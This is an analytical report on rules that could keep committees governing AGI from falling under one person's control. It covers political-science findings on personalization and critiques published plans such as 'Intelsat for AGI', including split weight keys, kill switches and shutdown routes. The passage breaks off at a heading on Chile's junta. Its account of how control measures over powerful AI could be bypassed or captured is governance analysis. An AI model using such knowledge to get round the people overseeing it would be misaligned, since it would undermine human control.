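# Rules to keep multi-key AGI bodies from falling under one person's control

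## Multi-key bodies and how one person comes to control them

A multi-key body is a committee that needs the consent of a set number of members for any major act, so no member can act alone. The name recalls bank vaults and missile launch rooms, where two people each have to turn a key. Some proposals for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would place the most powerful systems under such a committee. No company head, minister or president could then train, release or use these systems without the agreement of colleagues.

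These proposals respond to the fear that one person in sole command of such a powerful system could use it to escape every other restraint. A committee guards against this only while its members decide for themselves, and in shared leaderships they have often stopped doing so. Stalin began as one member of a collective Soviet leadership and Napoleon as one of three consuls, and both ended up with colleagues who could not refuse them anything. Constitution-writers have long tried to prevent this with ordinary rules about who appoints whom, how long people serve and how they lose their posts. An AGI body would have to rely on the same rules, so it matters whether they can stop a leader who is determined to break them.

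### Keys, thresholds and votes

A key-holder is a member whose consent counts towards the number that the body needs. In some designs, members hold shares of an actual cryptographic key, which software has divided so that only a set number of shares together will unlock the system. The required number is called the threshold and is usually written as t of n, where n is the number of key-holders and t is the number who must agree.

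The blocking number is the fewest key-holders who can stop an act by refusing. In a body of n members where t must approve, it is n − t + 1. For example, a body of nine with a threshold of six has a blocking number of four, because if four members refuse, only five remain. Raising the threshold makes it harder to act but easier to block action, and if all nine must approve, any one member has a veto.

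The same arithmetic determines how many allies a chair needs to take over the body. A chair with one key and five dependable colleagues can do anything the body can do. Three dependable colleagues are enough to block the chair's removal, a more modest but perhaps more useful power, if removal also takes six votes and the chair may vote on it. The four of them can then keep the chair in place by refusing.

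One person can come to control a multi-key body without any change to its charter. The minutes will still show six votes in favour, and the cryptography will still confirm that six shares went into the decision, but neither can show that six people made up their own minds. A key-holder's vote may be captured through loyalty, through pressure or by giving the seat to someone more compliant.

Whole states fall under one person's control in the same way. *The Law of Constitutional Capture* (Claus, 2025) argues that a constitution is effective because officials follow it when they expect other officials to follow it. If enough of them come to expect their colleagues to do whatever the leader wants, the leader's wishes become the real rule, and a "shadow system" of favours and fear operates inside institutions that look unchanged. On this view, the formal vote is the last thing to disappear, and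 it may never disappear, since a leader who controls the voters has every reason to keep holding votes.

### Personalization

Political scientists call this process personalization. In a multi-key body, it means that one member gains control at the expense of colleagues who could once restrain or remove them. The most influential definition comes from research on dictatorships. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz measure how far a ruler has "personal discretion and control over the key levers of power", unchecked by the bodies that can veto decisions in other regimes, especially the military high command and the ruling party's executive committee. *Personalism in Dictatorships*, by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, adopts their wording.

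Eight observable signs suggest that a ruler is gaining personal control of a regime. Four are civilian: the ruler makes office depend on personal loyalty, creates a new party, controls appointments to the party executive, or reduces that executive to a rubber stamp. The other four concern force: the ruler takes personal charge of the security apparatus, promotes loyal officers, sets up a paramilitary unit, or imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial. *How Personalist Politics is Changing Democracies*, a 2021 article from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that regimes dominated by one person rose from 23 per cent of autocracies in 1988 to 40 per cent in 2010.

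A group at the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA) wanted a definition that would also fit democracies. *Personnel, Institutions, and Power* (Llanos, Kuehn and colleagues, 2024) describes three mechanisms. In personnel management, the leader determines who holds the posts whose consent matters. In institutional engineering, the leader changes the rules or creates new bodies. In power arrogation, the leader uses extraordinary means such as threats, violence and bribery. The journal version, *Personnel Management, Institutional Engineering, and Coercion* (Richter, Llanos and colleagues, 2025), renamed the third mechanism "coercion". Most rules that a charter can contain bear on the first two mechanisms. They help only indirectly against bribes and threats, by making more people's consent necessary and each of those people harder to replace.

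The GIGA framework also separates authority, the power to decide, from oversight, the power to watch those who decide and to punish them. In an AGI body, a chair could leave every member's vote on releasing a system intact but cut off their access to the test results, which would make the votes worth little. Llanos and colleagues take a related idea from Dan Slater's work on Malaysia, which they summarize as packing, rigging and circumventing. Circumventing means moving decisions to another channel, so that the old committee still meets but has less and less to decide.

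Personalization can also stall. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) treat it as a gradual process that need not end in one-person rule, so rules that only slow it down may still help.

### The steps of a takeover

A leader who wants to control a committee usually starts by filling its vacancies. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda traced which of the eight signs came first under each of 466 dictators, using data up to 2010. On the civilian side, 166 began by tying posts to personal loyalty, and 83 per cent of those did so in their first year. On the military side, 139 began with loyal promotions alone. Only seven began with purges alone, and they lasted less than four years on average. An appointment threatens sitting members much less openly than a purge does, which is probably why leaders can make so many so soon. Two rules target this step. Under independent appointers, different constituencies, such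 as a government, a legislative chamber or a professional body, fill different seats, so the leader has few or no vacancies to fill. Under staggered terms, members' terms end on different dates, so only some seats fall vacant at once.

Filling seats takes time, which a long-serving chair has. Someone who chairs the body through several rounds of vacancies can outlast every colleague who remembers working under another chair, even if terms are staggered. Rotation rules guard against this by requiring the chair or the members to change after a fixed period. Leaders make efforts to escape such limits. Claus cites the Russian constitutional changes of 2020, which allowed Vladimir Putin to stay beyond the old limits on his presidency, and Xi Jinping's extension of his leadership beyond a decade in 2022.

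The third step is taking command of the security services. Commanding guards, police or soldiers makes it more dangerous for colleagues to refuse, so the corresponding rule bars the person who chairs the body from also holding the security command. Placing this step third is a simplification, because leaders who can take it earlier do. In Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's data, 42 dictators made personal control of the security apparatus their first military move, and 46 more combined it with promoting loyalists from the start.

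In an emergency, a leader can bypass colleagues whom the leader has not yet replaced. Llanos and colleagues describe the COVID-19 pandemic as such an opportunity, when lockdowns and other extraordinary measures coincided with attempts to concentrate power. The extreme case is Germany in March 1933, when the legislature passed an enabling law that let Hitler's cabinet make laws and even amend the constitution. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it, is meant to stop an emergency from becoming permanent.

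By this stage the leader may be strong enough to dismiss objectors. Twenty-nine dictators in the data made purges their second military move, on average about six years after their first, and their average time in power was 16 years. Some of that long tenure comes from how the group is defined, because rulers who fell early could not have carried out a late purge. The defence here is for-cause protection, a rule that an official can be removed only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct, rather than at will. A single dismissal is weak evidence of a power grab. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, point out that autocrats routinely appoint, demote and reshuffle people, and that some of their reasons are mundane.

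The last step is to survive a removal attempt. If colleagues try to remove the leader and fail, they leave the leader stronger. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, reviewing research on failed coups, explain that a failed attempt alerts the ruler to enemies inside the regime and for a time makes further threats less credible. A removal procedure that members can start and finish without the leader's cooperation is meant to keep an attempt from failing partway through.

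These figures describe rulers of countries, many of whom never really shared power with a committee, and the eight signs do not include staying on as chair or prolonging an emergency. The figures support the claim that appointing loyalists tends to come before purges, but they do not establish the whole sequence. They also do not show that these steps keep a ruler in office. The 93 dictators who took none of them mostly had very short tenures, but Escribà-Folch and Timoneda leave open whether these dictators lost power because they did not take the steps or lost it before they could.

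### Why colleagues fail to resist

Each step gives the other members a reason to object, since everyone on the committee is safer under a leader they can still restrain. But only the member who objects risks losing their seat, or worse, while colleagues who keep quiet get the same protection if the objection succeeds. This is a free-rider problem, and enlarging the committee can make it worse.

The volunteer's dilemma, a simple model from game theory, shows why. Suppose one objection is enough to stop the leader, each of n members gains b if somebody objects, and anyone who objects loses c, which is less than b. Members choose at the same time without consulting one another. If they all behave alike, each must be indifferent between objecting, worth b − c, and staying silent, worth b times the chance that someone else objects. The chance that nobody objects is then (c/b) raised to the power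 n/(n − 1). If c is a quarter of b and there are two members, each objects with probability 75 per cent, and nobody objects about 6 per cent of the time. With nine members, each objects with probability of only about 16 per cent, and nobody objects 21 per cent of the time.

In the six-of-nine body, it takes four refusals to block an act. If only three members refuse, the act goes ahead and they still suffer the consequences of refusing. A member who would gladly be the fourth to refuse may therefore be unwilling to be the first. Free riding is only part of the problem, because even members who are willing to accept their share of the consequences need some assurance that enough others will refuse too.

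A rival explanation is that members are too divided to restrain the leader. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that members of a regime can lose their influence over a dictator for lack of cohesion even where power-sharing is pervasive. Similarly, Geddes, Wright and Frantz argue that a leader can bargain with each faction separately and play them off against each other, winning their support with fewer concessions. Free riding and division look much the same from outside, because in both cases nobody objects. But free riding is a reason to keep a committee small, while the risk of factions is a reason to pick members who trust one another, which is hard to reconcile with choosing them through rival constituencies.

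### What a written rule can add

The usual reply is that a clear written rule helps colleagues act together, because they can all see when the leader breaks it. Weingast (1997; online 2014), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models policing officials as a coordination problem among citizens. In his account, limits on power last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect them, since no higher authority can make them do so.

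Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, shows how this might work inside a ruling group. His ruler collects revenue R per year and needs the help of n captains, each paid a wage of y, whenever a rival appears. Rivals arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year. Once the ruler has won, he is tempted to keep the captains' pay. If each captain deals with him separately, cheating one loses him only that captain's support. But suppose the captains belong to a court where they all learn of any breach, and a single complaint makes them all withdraw support. A ruler who cheats then keeps all the revenue until the next rival arrives, when he falls. With a discount rate of δ, cheating is worth R/(δ + λ), while paying the captains as promised is worth (R − ny)/(δ + λ − λp), where p is the chance of beating a rival with full support.

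Comparing the two amounts shows that the ruler can credibly promise the captains at most a share λp/(δ + λ) of the revenue. If, purely for illustration, p is one half and δ is 5 per cent, the ruler can promise up to 40 per cent when a rival appears every five years on average, but only about 8 per cent when a rival appears once a century. The threat works because the ruler will need the captains again. It weakens if he will need them less, either because rivals are rare or because machines could replace human supporters, as some fear of advanced AI. Myerson also proves that a ruler whom nobody can call to account would do better with more captains than he can credibly promise to pay, so he gains by accepting a court. That helps to explain why ambitious people sometimes agree to rules that constrain them, though the court in the model protects only the captains' pay.

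A court publicizes a breach, and a written rule defines in advance what counts as one. "The chair leaves office on 1 March" does this well because on 2 March everyone can see whether the chair has left and knows that everyone else can see it too. Under a vague rule such as "The chair shall consult colleagues adequately", each member has to guess whether the others regard the same conduct as a breach.

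A careful leader can exploit that difference. Claus collects cases in which governments dismantled checks through small legal changes, each too technical or too ordinary to rally opposition. He also cites David Landau's observation that such methods are interchangeable, so a leader who cannot amend a provision may get the same result by packing the court that interprets it. A bright line therefore protects little beyond the specific act it forbids. It also needs defenders who can withhold something the leader needs. *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* (2025) argues generally that rules limiting the majority strengthen a constitution when they protect groups with the power to disrupt it. For an AGI body, this suggests that a key-holder backed by an independent government or service is harder to ignore than an eminent person without such backing.

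### The case against a single chief

Claus (2024) argues in *Tyranny of the One* that checks around a powerful leader will generally fail, and he would abolish the post. A chief executive's ordinary powers to hire, fire, spend and command let one person reward loyalty and punish independence throughout the government, including in the courts and legislatures that are supposed to hold the executive in check. A single top post also attracts people who want to dominate and turns politics into a contest to capture it. He concludes that power must be shared inside the executive as well as between the branches.

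He cites as support a count of democratic breakdowns in the twentieth century, 12 in presidential systems and 21 in parliamentary ones, both of which normally have one chief executive. The count cannot show that the single post caused the failures, because nearly all democracies have one, including those that survived. His explanation of why a single post would cause failures is more persuasive.

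The argument for a multi-key body over a single AI director also gives a reason to worry about such bodies. Claus notes that dictatorships under fairly collegial military juntas end sooner than other dictatorships, and he argues that a committee that is not accountable to a public either moves towards democracy or falls under one member's control. An AGI committee that the public cannot remove could resemble a junta in that respect, however well its charter distributes the keys.

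### Three grades of evidence

This report grades each rule by how strongly the historical record supports it. A rule is *supported* if it held against leaders who tried to break it, in several cases or in comparative data. It is *mixed* if it held only under identifiable conditions. It is *unproven* if nobody has tested it, or if its effect cannot be distinguished from that of the balance of power that produced it.

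Survival alone counts for little under this scheme, because governments do not adopt rules at random. Anne Meng finds, according to Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's summary, that leaders who start out strong, such as founding presidents after independence and officers who seize power in a coup, seldom build institutions that bind them. Binding rules will therefore tend to appear where the leader started out weak. If that leader later shows restraint, the rule may be the cause, or the leader's weakness may explain both. The most informative cases are those in which a leader grew strong after the rule was in place and then tried to get around it.

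In Switzerland, it is hard to separate the effect of a joint executive from the effect of a divided legislature. The seven members of the Federal Council have governed jointly, in one form or another, for almost two centuries, and none has taken control. Claus's main example is Christoph Blocher, a billionaire whose party won more votes than any other and who gained a seat on the council. As one of seven, he was in no position to dominate it, and after one term the Federal Assembly, which elects the council, declined to re-elect him. But Claus also explains that proportional representation keeps any party from winning a majority in the legislature, and that the major parties have long divided the council seats by agreement. Blocher never had the votes to take over, and a single president might have fared no better if the same divided assembly had chosen him and could decline to re-elect him.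 The Swiss record is good evidence that the whole arrangement is stable, but it doesn't show how much of that stability a committee of seven would keep in a country where one party held most of the seats.

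## What published plans for AGI bodies specify

Published plans for AGI bodies are precise about votes, shares and machinery, but much vaguer about the people who would cast them. The most detailed plan is "Intelsat for AGI", a design for an international project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world might handle the arrival of AGI. The design is named after Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to build and own a global satellite network. Forethought offers it as a tentative best guess and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but attached a draft treaty in plain English from which readers can work out who could outvote whom.

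### Intelsat for AGI

Under Forethought's plan, member governments would pay for a joint project and hire one or more existing AI companies to develop the technology. They would block others from training the most advanced models without the project's approval. Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany control essential steps in making advanced chips, so they could cut off supplies to a partner that broke the agreement. China could join later, but Forethought presumes that the US would not accept it as a founder.

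Votes would follow equity. The US would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that train no frontier models of their own without permission and do not attack members. The remaining 23 per cent would go on sale in stages to later members, including companies, which would get no votes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that the voting weights are meant to stay fixed because, if votes followed population, a country could seize control after AGI by multiplying its citizens, including digital ones.

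A country would need more than 1 per cent of the investment to sit on the board of governors. The eight smaller founders would average just under 2 per cent each. If shares followed the size of each economy, New Zealand could fall short of the threshold and be a founder without a seat.

Most decisions would take a simple majority, which the US would have by itself. Forethought intends the US to run the project day to day, with other countries influencing only a small number of decisions, according to its overview of the research, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). It expects the US to refuse a weaker role, and it thinks a few well-chosen limits would secure most of the benefit.

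A longer list of "major decisions" needs wider agreement. It includes choosing the company, deploying a model, releasing its weights, excluding would-be members, enforcing the project's agreements and amending the treaty. It also includes constraints on the values developers train into the AI, which Forethought suggests should prevent loyalty to any single country or person. The list does not include appointing the person who runs the project or the people who guard it, so by default these would be ordinary decisions that the US could make alone. This is a serious gap if would-be autocrats usually begin by filling posts.

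### Who can outvote whom

In Forethought's summary of the plan, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders must therefore consent, so the US would have to persuade five others. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares, any four of them, with 7.5 per cent of the equity between them, could block a major decision.

The draft treaty leaves the consent test out and asks only for two-thirds of "vote share". How much protection remains depends on how one reads that phrase, because some of the equity carries no votes. Suppose companies bought the whole 23 per cent:

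| How to count vote share | Total | US share |
|---|---|---|
| All equity counts, including shares without votes | 100 | 52.0% |
| Company shares drop out | 77 | 67.5% |
| Company shares and those of countries in good standing drop out | 67 | 77.6% |

If all equity counts, the US needs another 14⅔ points to reach two-thirds. The other eight founders have 15 points in total, so a decision backed by the US and all eight would pass by a third of a point. If the eight hold equal shares, losing any one of them would block the decision unless later members made up the difference. If company shares don't count, the US reaches two-thirds alone once companies have bought 22 points, which is less than the amount on offer, because 52 is exactly two-thirds of the remaining 78.

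The outcome in the last row is possible because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, while countries in good standing need not be members. If those countries have no votes either, the US reaches two-thirds once companies have bought 12 points. The 23 per cent would be sold in stages, so if unsold shares don't count, the US would start with at least 52 out of 77, which is already more than two-thirds.

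Amending the treaty is also a major decision under the same test, so a country with two-thirds of the vote could remove any other limits in it. These flaws look unintended, since Forethought wants meaningful constraints on American power over the most important decisions. It could fix the draft by again requiring the founders' consent, including for amendments, and by defining which shares count.

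A repaired draft would still treat each country as one voter. Whoever instructs the American delegate controls 52 per cent of the votes, and the plan lets each government decide who gives those instructions. The design guards against domination by one country, but it guards against domination by one person only where that person would need other countries' votes. Forethought argues that if one government became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. That is plausible for major decisions under the six-of-nine rule, but much less so for the ordinary decisions that the US makes alone.

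### Splitting the key to the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model if they have enough computing power. In addition to using votes, Forethought's plan would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. A forum copy of the proposal, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, names Shamir's Secret Sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, as a possible method.

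In the usual arrangement, software encrypts the weights with a long random number, the key, and then divides the key. Suppose the key is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The software draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5 and has a random slope, say 3. It gives the first holder the line's height one step to the right of the axis, which is 8. The second holder gets the height after two steps, 11, and the third gets the height after three, 14. Then the software erases the key. The holders of 8 and 14 know two points on the line, so they can redraw it and see that it crosses the axis at 5. The holder of 8 alone learns nothing useful about the key, because a line through that one point could cross the axis at any height.

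For six of nine founders, a curve takes the place of the line:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

In the formula f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵, s is the key, the five a's are random, and founder number i receives f(i). Any six shares determine the formula and therefore the key. Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, so five founders who pooled their shares could not narrow down the key at all. For a threshold of t shares, the highest power of x is t − 1.

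This protects a stored file very well, but it controls only the unlocking. To run a model, a data centre must hold the weights in usable form, and a commercial AGI would be running all the time, so its weights would rarely be locked away. Once six founders have agreed to unlock the weights for any purpose, whoever controls the machines could copy them or set the model to other work without asking again. The weights also exist unencrypted on the computers that trained the model. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that no single party sees whole, but for large models they need far more computing power than ordinary methods. Even then, the founders would decide only whether the model runs, and an operator would still choose what to ask of it.

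### Kill switches and the interim term

Forethought's plan would spread the project's data centres across the founding countries, with half of them in the US. Because the US might take full control of the data centres once AGI exists, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that shut them down. Unlocking the weights would take six founders, but if any founder can use the switches alone, a shutdown would take only one. A single founder could then protect itself against the rest, or threaten a shutdown to force concessions from them.

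The forum copy acknowledges that the US might not accept this, and outlines a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and, if it objects, can destroy only that fraction. If each founder owned the chips located on its own territory, the US would keep half the computing power whatever the others did.

Kill switches may also conflict with security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends disconnecting such data centres from outside networks, which rules out remote shutdown. Under its plan, even a president's order to stop would go through a designated person on site. In an international project, that person might be an American in an American facility, and a foreign government requesting a shutdown could be asking them to defy Washington. Kill switches also cannot recall weights that someone has already copied. The draft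 treaty includes neither the kill switches nor the divided weights.

Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, to be replaced by "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. Forethought argues that people will design a better permanent system after more thought and with AGI to help them. But the draft does not provide for the project's powers to lapse if the members fail to agree, so the country that gains most from the interim terms could keep them in force by prolonging the negotiations.

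The start of the five-year limit is also uncertain. The treaty defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AI had reached that point. Anyone who influenced the committee would therefore influence the deadline, a problem that a fixed date such as 2045 avoids. Five years may be far too long in any case. Forethought itself argues that a fast enough jump from AGI to superintelligence could turn the first project into a de facto world government. By the time the members renegotiated, the strongest of them might no longer need the others' chips, money or consent.

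### An expert board for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a different scenario, in which the US government centralizes AGI development under its control. She takes no position on whether it should. Her multi-key element is a civilian-led board of technical experts, which would get its authority from an act of Congress. At each checkpoint, the project's technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. The checkpoints come before training, after its main phase, before internal use of the model, and before each expansion of the model's access to systems, data or computing power. Decisions that are easy to reverse would need only a simple majority.

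Her board would have more control over how a model is used than Forethought's lock on the weights, because permission to run a model for one purpose would not cover another. Board members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors, and could order the technical teams to report to them. An internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team would also supply evidence. A chair who wanted to weaken the board's vote by withholding test results would therefore have to block several sources of information.

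She does not specify the board's size or what counts as a supermajority, but she recommends the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for appointments. The president appoints up to five members of the safety board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. If a supermajority meant two-thirds, a board of five would need four votes. No party could supply all four, and any two members could block a decision. But the same president nominates all five members and can look for a pliable independent to provide the fourth vote, so this barrier is weaker than it seems.

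The board's remit leaves more room for one person to take control. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board as far as possible to technical safety, partly to avoid concentrating power in the board itself, and would leave the strategic use of AI to the rest of the government. She treats the concentration of power that a government project might cause as outside the scope of her report, but urges others to take it seriously. A separate division would prepare plans for several crises, including "internal power grabs". But if a president wanted to use a technically safe model against domestic opponents, the board would have certified that the model worked as intended and would have no clear ground for refusing.

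Other plans focus on who should take part. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium on everyone else. This would make its internal rules even more important, since anyone who captured MAGIC would face no rival developer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) avoids a dominant American vote by proposing a partnership of mid-sized "bridge powers". The partnership would start from a weaker position. According to the blueprint, the US has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent.

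### Which of the six rules the plans contain

Forethought and Hastings-Woodhouse both give some thought to who appoints the key-holders. On most of the other rules their designs are blank.

| Rule | Intelsat for AGI | Expert board for a US project |
|---|---|---|
| Independent appointers | Yes: each government sends its own representative, but one government has 52% of the equity | Partly: president and Senate, with a limit on members from one party |
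| Staggered terms | No | Not specified |
| Rotation | No | Not for the board, though the staff post that carries out pause orders could rotate |
| Bar on combined offices | No | Partly: civilian-led, with no explicit ban on holding another post |
| Sunset clause | Partly: a deadline for new terms, but no lapse of powers | No |
| Protection from dismissal | No | Not specified |

These omissions matter more for the expert board than for an intergovernmental body. A delegate to an intergovernmental body is supposed to follow their government's instructions, and a government that could not recall its delegate would be unlikely to join. The government is therefore the real key-holder, and the protection comes from having several governments that do not answer to one another. Experts are there to exercise independent judgement, which offers little protection if the president can replace them after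 an unwelcome vote. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse uses as her model, has some of the protections her board lacks. Its statute gives members staggered terms and lists the grounds for removing them.

### The case against a central body

Even a well-designed committee may be worse than having no central project. Researchers at Forethought disagree about this. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues, with great uncertainty, that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power. With several projects, a person who captured one would still have to contend with the others.

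The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed "open global investment", which would leave AGI development to companies. People and governments around the world could buy shares, and the companies would follow stricter corporate governance than usual within a framework that the government sets. He argues that this is imperfect but more practical than a project modelled on the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, particularly if AGI arrives soon. Selling shares would spread ownership widely without a new treaty, but control would be harder to spread because small shareholders seldom restrain a determined chief executive.

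In July 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project published another alternative, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". In this scenario, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains that existing companies would keep training their own models, in data centres that both governments could inspect. The two countries would set a common ceiling on capabilities and raise it together, with other countries taking part as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". No single project would own the technology, so nobody could seize all of it by taking control of one committee.

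*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same forecasters, describes an oversight committee going wrong. Company leaders and government officials jointly form the committee to oversee the leading American developer. In the ending where humans keep control, only a very small group holds it. Astral Codex Ten sums up the scenario's two possible outcomes as "oligarchy or extinction".

Plan A needs a way to settle what the common ceiling allows, and a critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that it has none. When a risky training method appears in the scenario, the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. Nations ban a practice if most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. Each country's leverage is its ability to destroy the other's computing power, though it would lose its own by doing so. The essay argues that an agreement ought to narrow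 the bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are supposed to, and that neither government would expose its economy this way without knowing how the two would resolve a quarrel.

Voting rules in small committees support the objection. With two members, a decision needs either both votes, which gives each member a veto, or one vote, which lets either act alone. A third voter could break ties, but according to the essay, Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to give anyone else that power. One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thinks even an unstructured deal would improve on the present, because more companies in more countries would have frontier AI and the public could see how they trained it.

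Near the end of the scenario, the governments hand ultimate control of things like nuclear weapons to AI systems they have come to trust. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a coup leader who orders a launch, which the AI refuses. The AI in effect becomes a key-holder that nobody can bribe or dismiss, and the safeguard then depends on who decided what it would refuse.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues the opposite, though not in direct response to Bostrom or Plan A. It says corporate governance was not designed to control political power and has not been tested for that. A chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or start ignoring it once AGI made its approval unnecessary. Even if the board kept control, power would rest with the largest shareholders. Forethought also expects governments to step in anyway, and fears that they would then build a national project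 hastily and without partners. It presents these as reasons to prefer a multilateral project if the first AGI project might turn into a world government, and says other considerations could outweigh them. The forum copy adds that its author has grown more hesitant about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what people intend.

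The objection to companies is strong, but the head of an international project could also outwit or ignore a board. The project would be safer if other governments could refuse. In Intelsat for AGI, their ability to do so depends heavily on the founders' consent, the kill switches and the divided weights, all of which are missing from the draft treaty. Including them would give the plan a check that corporate law lacks. As drafted, and if company shares are not counted, the plan comes close to an American project with foreign investors.

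### What exists in October 2026

No multi-key body for AGI exists, as far as public reports show. The nearest recent development is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a late-October briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to oversee the rest.

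Those committees have some of the features needed to check a chief executive. They would receive reports directly from the auditors as well as from company staff, and would be responsible for getting problems fixed. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, the accord is not a law and creates no common government-appointed auditor. Each company designates its own committee. The committee's members hold no keys, because nothing in the published accounts requires their consent before the company trains or releases a model.

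On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The president can dismiss both Clayton and Bessent from their government posts at will. Clayton, who leads the force, also oversees the country's intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. If the force gained the power to approve or block AI systems, he would hold two roles that a bar on combined offices is meant to keep separate.

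## Seats filled by independent appointers

When several governments, chambers, courts or services each choose some of a committee's members, no single person can fill it with followers, which is the usual first step of a takeover. A leader who makes every appointment can gain control of a nine-member body by waiting for seats to fall vacant. If nine appointers fill one seat each, the leader has to persuade, bribe or replace several of them, and each attempt may fail or alert the others.

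Independent appointment protects less against bribes and threats aimed at sitting members. An appointer with a right of recall can replace a member who has started siding with the leader. But members who fear recall will vote as their appointer wishes, so the leader can pressure the appointer instead, and the protection then depends on whether the appointer can resist.

### Nine seats and a threshold of six

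Suppose, for illustration, that a leader has a 20 per cent chance of capturing any given appointer, and that capturing an appointer gives the leader control of every seat it fills. If one appointer fills all nine seats, the leader has a 20 per cent chance of controlling the whole body.

Now suppose nine appointers fill one seat each, and capturing one makes it no easier to capture the next. The chance of capturing exactly k seats is then

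C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k seats out of nine. For exactly six seats, this comes to 84 × 0.000064 × 0.512, or about 0.28 per cent. Adding the chances for seven, eight and nine seats brings the total to 0.3 per cent. Blocking takes only four seats, and the chance of capturing at least that many is 8.6 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the captures are independent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance of one event that captures every seat together, such as a coup or an emergency in which all the appointers defer to the same person, the chance of full control becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.003, or 10.3 per cent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the single event, so adding more appointers of the same kind would barely reduce it.

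| Who fills the nine seats | Chance of control (six or more) | Chance of blocking (four or more) |
|---|---|---|
| One appointer | 20% | 20% |
| Three appointers with three seats each | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Nine appointers with one seat each | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| Nine appointers, plus a 10% chance of one event that captures them all | 10.3% | 17.7% |

If three appointers each fill three of a body's nine seats, the leader needs two of them to control the body or to block it, because one brings only three seats. The body therefore gives much less protection than its number of seats suggests.

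A chair who already holds a key is in a better position than an outsider. If separate appointers fill the other eight seats, the chair has a 1 per cent chance of capturing the five needed for control and a 20.3 per cent chance of capturing the three needed to block. So if removing the chair takes six votes and the chair may vote, there is about a one-in-five chance that the chair cannot be removed.

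Weak appointers can undo the benefit. If the leader has an even chance of capturing each of the nine, the chance of control rises to 25 per cent. If the chance of capturing each one is above about 68 per cent, nine appointers are slightly worse than one, because the leader needs to capture only six of them.

### Legal independence and a power base

A law can make an appointer independent by forbidding anyone to give it orders. This works as long as the leader obeys the law or somebody else enforces it. An appointer with its own power base, such as territory, tax revenue or troops, can keep refusing orders even after the legal protection has failed, and the leader has to consider the consequences of that refusal.

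Under military rule, Chile's comptroller general was independent only in law. He had the power to review whether the executive's decrees were lawful, and the comptroller Héctor Humeres ruled illegal a referendum that the country's ruler, General Augusto Pinochet, had planned on his government's record. *Cabinet change in Santiago* (1978), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reports that a former labour minister of Pinochet's replaced Humeres shortly before the vote and reversed the ruling. The referendum went ahead in January 1978, and Pinochet won 75 per cent of the vote.

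Humeres's office had strong formal powers, but unlike the commanders who shared power with Pinochet, he had no organization behind him that could make replacing him difficult.

### Chile's military junta

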